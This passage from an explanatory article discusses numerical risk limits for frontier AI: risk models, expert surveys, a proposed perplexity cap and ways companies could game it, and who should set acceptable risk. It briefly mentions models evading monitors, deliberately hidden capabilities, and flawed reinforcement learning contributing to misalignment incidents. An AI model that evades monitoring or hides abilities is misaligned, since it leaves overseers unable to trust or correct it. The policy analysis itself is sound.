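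The risk models' description of current AI also became outdated quickly. In the late-2025 setting, the best systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of a harder benchmark based on real software flaws. Less than a year later, Astra was finding previously unknown flaws in a major browser. Murray and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and advise against using them directly for decisions. SaferAI plans to test the risk models against real incidents but has not yet done so. It is now applying the method to weapons of mass destruction, but is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

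### Many small questions or one large one

In the comments on SaferAI's post, one commenter doubted that multiplying dozens of small estimates was better than showing experts the AI model and asking how much damage it would do. The commenter suggested that a chain of estimates might leave out effects that matter more than any single step, such as a rush of new attackers once an attack proves profitable, or better defences as losses grow. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It accepted that errors from combining the answers might cancel out this advantage, and hopes to try both methods.

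GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combines case studies and a risk model with a small survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to study worms, programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. Respondents considered a scenario in which widely available AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the powerful exploits that such worms need. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The respondents disagreed about which policies on release and safeguards would reduce the risk most.

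*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on how severe the harm from a range of AI risks would be over five years. A larger panel reduces any one person's influence, but it cannot correct a mistake that most members share. The severity scale was also a problem in a pilot, where the $10 billion threshold for "catastrophic" financial loss proved too low because some estimates of existing damage already exceeded it.

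### What rough estimates can settle

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends building several models with different assumptions and comparing their results, as climate scientists do. If the results agree, analysts can be more confident in them, although models that rely on the same experts or benchmarks could agree and still be wrong. Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones matter and where better evidence would help most, but this doesn't show whether the overall estimate is right.

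The workshop's participants pointed out that most current risk models probably give only a lower bound, since analysts can cover just a small share of the possible attacks. A lower bound is enough to show that an AI model exceeds a limit. If the limit is 1 expected death a year and a handful of scenarios add up to 3, adding more scenarios can't bring the total below the limit. But if they add up to 0.3, the scenarios that nobody modelled might still push the total over it. A developer therefore needs an upper bound to approve a release against a limit, and that is what existing methods are least able to provide.

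Risk estimates are better suited to choosing between safeguards than to checking whether a risk is within a limit. Two models can give different figures for total damage even when the same safeguard reduces it most in both. In the worked example, halving the rate at which safeguards fail halves the risk, whether the true risk is 0.1 or 10 deaths a year.

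## Arguments for and against numerical limits, and who should set them

Poor estimates weaken the case for numerical limits on AI risk but aren't a decisive objection, because a limit can also constrain a company's later decisions and let outsiders see what the company has decided. Koessler and colleagues make most of the arguments for such limits and raise several of the main objections.

### Fixing the limit first

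A company that sets its risk limit before the assessment can't adjust the limit to fit the result. Koessler and colleagues concede, however, that the company then faces pressure to produce an estimate below the limit. NASA's managers may have given in to similar pressure when they put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. The argument for setting limits in advance is strongest if someone outside the company makes or checks the estimate.

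A numerical limit also makes it easier to see when a company lowers its standards, which companies will want to do as competition grows. Anyone can see that changing a published limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 makes it ten times weaker, whereas readers can't tell whether replacing "sufficiently minimize" with "appropriately mitigate" weakens a commitment. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it welcomed California's SB 53 as a way to stop companies from quietly abandoning commitments.

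A numerical limit can be misleading, however, if its scope changes. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators of rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, even though the new limit was more than three times as high as each of the old ones. Conversely, a company could loosen its limit without changing the number by counting fewer harms.

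Stelling and colleagues care most about outside scrutiny. To check a release decision, an outsider has to know how much risk the company estimated and how much it allows. Companies don't publish how much they allow, so outsiders can't check the decision, however much testing is reported. Publishing a limit would not be enough if a company redacted the evidence for its estimate, as Anthropic did with much of what METR saw. But readers can at least see how close a decision was to a numerical limit, which they can't do when the limit is "very low". For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97.

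### Comparing hazards, and the limit nobody wrote down

Capability thresholds for different hazards may unintentionally allow very different amounts of risk. Suppose a company's thresholds in effect allow 10 expected deaths a year from cyberattacks and 0.1 from biological weapons. If another $1 million of safeguards would prevent 2 expected deaths from cyberattacks but only 0.01 from biological weapons, the company would save 200 times as many lives by spending it on cyber safeguards. Koessler and colleagues argue that limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would lead companies to allocate safety resources more consistently. They admit that a company could achieve the same consistency with risk estimates alone.

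A common unit would also let readers compare companies, but only if the companies estimate risk in the same way. The revised estimates for Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two nuclear plants of the same design, show how much a change of method can affect the result. Two AI companies with the same limit but different methods could differ more in the risk they actually accept than two companies with different limits.

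The last argument for numerical limits is that companies already accept risk. No release is free of risk, so a company that releases a model accepts some level of it, whether or not it states that level. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that may be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon.

*Acceptable Risk* (1981), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and several colleagues, argues that people accept options, each with its own costs, benefits and risks, rather than risks by themselves. A patient might agree to an operation with a 1 in 100 risk of death if the alternative is dying of cancer, but refuse the same risk from cosmetic surgery. Similarly, a company's decision to release a model shows that it preferred release to the alternatives, not that it had a particular level of risk in mind. Even so, distaste for putting a number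 on possible deaths is not a good reason to leave it out, because the company is trading risk against benefit with or without the number.

### Weak estimates and convenient ones

Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against risk thresholds is that AI risk is hard to estimate. People can use a limit to judge a model only if they can tell whether the model's risk exceeds it, and current estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Applying a limit strictly would therefore block some safe models and allow some dangerous ones, while giving a false impression of precision.

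Yet a judgment that a company has "sufficiently minimized" a risk depends on the same unknown facts, so leaving out the number does not make the decision better informed. A company can also build in a margin for error. Suppose its limit is 1 in 1,000 a year and its estimates may be up to ten times too low. If it accepts only estimates below 1 in 10,000, the true risk will stay within the limit. But it will also reject a model whose risk it correctly estimates at 1 in 5,000. Whoever sets the limit has to decide whether it is worse to accept a model that exceeds the limit or to reject one that meets it, and Koessler and colleagues treat that as a value judgment.

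Uncertainty also makes it easier to game a limit. A company whose product depends on a low estimate can choose convenient assumptions at each step, and the resulting number gives its decision "an added veneer of plausibility". Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or require companies to use more assessors, including outsiders. Companies could also ask separate assessors about separate steps of a biological attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily tell what answer the company needs. Splitting up the steps helps less if the assessors share a bias. If five assessors each underestimate the probability of their step by 20%, the combined estimate is 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the true probability.

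### Benefits, extinction and lawsuits

A risk worth taking for a cancer drug may not be worth taking for a toy. A limit based on risk alone doesn't account for this difference, so it will sometimes block a model that would do far more good than harm. Google DeepMind's phrase "balancing safety with innovation" and Anthropic's cost-benefit test reflect this objection. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can consider benefits when they set the limit, by allowing more risk from more beneficial activities. Shipping regulators, for example, calculated aviation's benefit per death, using companies' revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships.

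Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since many people who benefit from a scientific discovery never pay the company whose model made it. Tying the risk limit to revenue would also let a company impose more risk just by selling more. But setting the limit in advance at least prevents a company from raising its estimate of the benefits after it has seen the risk.

If extinction is infinitely severe, no probability of it above zero is acceptable, so the limit would have to be zero. But a limit of zero would forbid almost everything, possibly including research that lowers the risk of extinction from other sources.

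At least one scientist reportedly set a limit above zero. Some physicists on the American atomic bomb project had worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped to lead the project. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped it if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations gave slightly less. About 2.3 billion people were alive during the project, so that limit allowed nearly 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later insisted that ignition had never been possible, so the figure may misrepresent the physics. This is a coherent way to set a limit on the risk of extinction, but a few people in a secret project would have been setting it for everyone else.

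Published numbers can also create legal exposure. If a company states that it tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal attack and the attack happens, the victims' lawyers can quote the figure as proof that the company knew the danger and went ahead. Writing only "low" gives them less to quote, so the company's own lawyers have reason to advise against a number. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found some support for this worry in experiments with mock jurors, published in 2000. The jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save.

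A limit set by a regulator would reduce this problem, because a company could show that it had met a public standard. American courts usually treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence, so a company that complied could still be held liable. The objection is therefore stronger against asking companies to volunteer numbers than against numerical limits in general.

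### Going first

A company that limits only itself may fall behind less careful rivals, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits that all developers share. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

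The argument supports common limits, but it doesn't justify having no limit. A company could publish the level of risk it thinks every developer should meet, estimate how far its own models exceed it, and say what would have to change before it could comply. This would cause the company some embarrassment but no delay. Companies also seem able to withstand short delays. Besides OpenAI's pause, Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks in late November, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Neither case shows that a company could withstand stopping for a year.

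### A common limit on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a common limit on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. If *p₁* to *pₙ* are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

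log-perplexity = −(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*

A lower figure means better predictions. At a log-perplexity of 0.9, the model gives the right token a typical probability of about 41%, and at 0.7, about 50%. Developers also call this "pretraining loss" because they measure it after the first stage of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning.

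OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, measured on part of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to not crossing a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring.

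Altman and Brockman backed the measure on 30 November. They wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that they did not specify where the threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Critics quickly found ways the measure could mislead. Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each giving it a total log-probability of −90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.9 and about 0.69. A limit that barred models with log-perplexities below 0.7 would bar only the second model. Auditors could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens.

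Gaming is harder to correct. The limit forbids low perplexity, so a company that wants to evade it has to make its model look worse at prediction than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns a probability of zero to every token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite even though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but a company could find subtler ones, and it might be unclear whether an unusual training method was meant to evade the limit.

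Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

The first is that it misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. Faisal gives his figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability:

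| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. His third, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

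A cap on perplexity could still be useful, although these objections show that it would be incomplete. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that when perplexity stays the same, models with downloadable weights improve about half as fast as the best such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed for the leading companies, but if it held for them, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress.

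Larsen and colleagues also support the cap on balance. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it at least uses a concrete measure. They want competent auditors to read the training code and data and try to bring out any abilities a company has deliberately hidden. They would also prefer a limit on better training methods, since companies could otherwise keep discovering them and use them all at once when the cap is lifted. Kaplan wants auditors too, along with measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies therefore disagree more about what to measure than about having shared limits.

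These measures all concern what models can do or how fast they improve, and none is a limit on risk. A model just above a perplexity cap of 0.7 has the same perplexity whether its developer keeps it behind strong filters or gives it to anyone who asks. The cap would also stay the same if the number of would-be attackers rose tenfold. To justify a cap of 0.7 rather than 0.65, a developer would have to estimate how much the danger differs between the two and decide how much danger to allow.

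### Using risk to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose a middle position, in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then make decisions mainly by the capability thresholds. After choosing a risk threshold, a company would model how a capability could lead to harm, starting with a few important scenarios. It would then identify the level of capability at which the risk becomes unacceptable, and the safeguards needed to bring it back below the threshold. When deciding whether to release a model, its staff would mostly test for the capability, which they can do far more reliably than estimate the risk.

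The risk threshold should only help a company decide where to set its capability threshold. The company should also consider expert judgment and principles of safe design, such as having several independent safeguards. Even if a capability threshold seems too loose based on the company's estimates, the company may keep it because the capability has substantial benefits or because there is good reason to distrust the estimates.

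Risk thresholds can also directly inform a release decision, as one consideration among several. This is useful when a capability threshold was badly chosen or has become outdated. For example, if far more people try to misuse a model than the company assumed, the model's estimated risk may cross the risk threshold even though its test scores have not changed. The company might then have to run more tests, perhaps with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the decision.

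Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds an increasingly direct role if estimates become more reliable. To make them more reliable, they want companies and regulators to improve their methods, practise estimating, and collect data on near misses and small-scale harm. Someone would still have to decide when the estimates are good enough. A sensible test would be whether teams working separately reach similar figures and whether their forecasts of minor incidents come true.

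Developers have adopted only the last part of this proposal. They rely on capability thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues found no stated probability of harm behind them. A company could also abuse the freedom to treat a risk threshold as only one consideration, much as it can with OpenAI's "holistic judgment", but it would have to say that it was exceeding its own limit and explain why. The proposal is modest because companies could override the number they publish, which also answers much of the objection about weak estimates.

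A threshold also needs a defined scope. Koessler and colleagues list the choices: which harms count, over what period, where in the world, and how directly the model must have caused them. When AI adds to an existing danger, they usually prefer to limit the absolute increase in risk, because the same percentage rise can mean very different numbers of deaths. A 5% rise in deaths from heart disease would kill hundreds of thousands more people a year, while a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks would kill fewer than one. Anthropic defines a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a catastrophe as a proportional rise of 50% or more, which has the same weakness because the absolute increase depends on how likely the catastrophe already was.

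### What people accept and what they put up with

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have mainly set acceptable levels of risk by copying other industries, weighing costs and benefits, or looking at the risks people already take. Copying gives no clear answer for large accidents, because the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

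The engineer Chauncey Starr tried the third method in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with estimates of their benefits. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones with the same benefit. If people accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death from a hobby, for example, they would accept only 1 in 10 million from an equally beneficial technology that someone else imposes on them. Starr also concluded that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

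Fischhoff and colleagues doubted that accident statistics reveal which risks people find acceptable, since people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or have no alternative. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought current risks were too high. They would accept more risk from more beneficial activities, as Starr had found, but their standards also depended on qualities such as how new a risk was and how well people understood it. A small group of civically active Americans doesn't represent the public, but the result undermines any argument that people's continued use of AI shows they accept its risks.

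Many of the people a chatbot puts at risk do not use it. Its users have chosen to, but a person killed in a biological attack that the chatbot made possible may never have heard of it. Developers can't ask everyone for consent, and giving each of 8 billion people a veto would also stop anyone from building a power station. Regulators have used stricter limits as a partial substitute for consent. HSE's ceiling for risks imposed on the public is a tenth of its ceiling for workers, a much smaller gap than Starr's factor of 1,000.

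Surveys show that many people want more caution about AI, but pollsters rarely ask what probability of harm people would tolerate. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns on this issue, but its result is consistent with a Gallup survey from the same year, in which 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

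Wanting AI "proven safe" does not imply wanting a limit of zero, since most of the survey's respondents presumably accept the risks of flying and driving. They might answer very differently if a survey described the benefits they would lose or compared the risk with that of air travel. Asking about 1 in a million versus 1 in 10 million would probably reveal little, because few people have an intuitive sense of such small probabilities.

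### Companies, regulators or the public

Companies know their models best and can set limits immediately. But they profit from loose limits and have no authority to decide what risks other people should bear. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds, but think regulators have the most legitimacy to define them. Regulators are accountable to elected governments and have information that companies lack, such as intelligence about terrorists. Regulators would still need detailed information from companies about what the models can do and how people use them.

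Regulators can be slow, though. The NRC took seven years after Three Mile Island to adopt its safety goals, and an AI company might release dozens of models in that time. A company's own limit would be useful in the meantime if the company made clear that the limit was provisional and that a regulator could overrule it.

Public deliberation could help choose the level. A randomly selected group of citizens could spend several days hearing from experts and then compare concrete options, such as delaying a medical advance by a year or accepting a slightly higher chance of an attack. Regulators could translate the group's choice into a probability and an F/N line, and companies could derive capability thresholds from them. The citizens would still depend on whoever chose the experts and described the options, and elected politicians would have to take responsibility for the result. Altman and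 Brockman accept that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't specify how society should make that decision.

National institutions can't fully solve the problem of consent, because a model released in California can help someone attack people in Nairobi, who have no vote there. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wants an international body that could slow AI development. Such a body could give more of the people at risk a say, but its members would have to agree on an acceptable level of risk. Even Britain and the Netherlands have used limits that differ by a factor of 500 on how often an industrial accident may kill 50 people.
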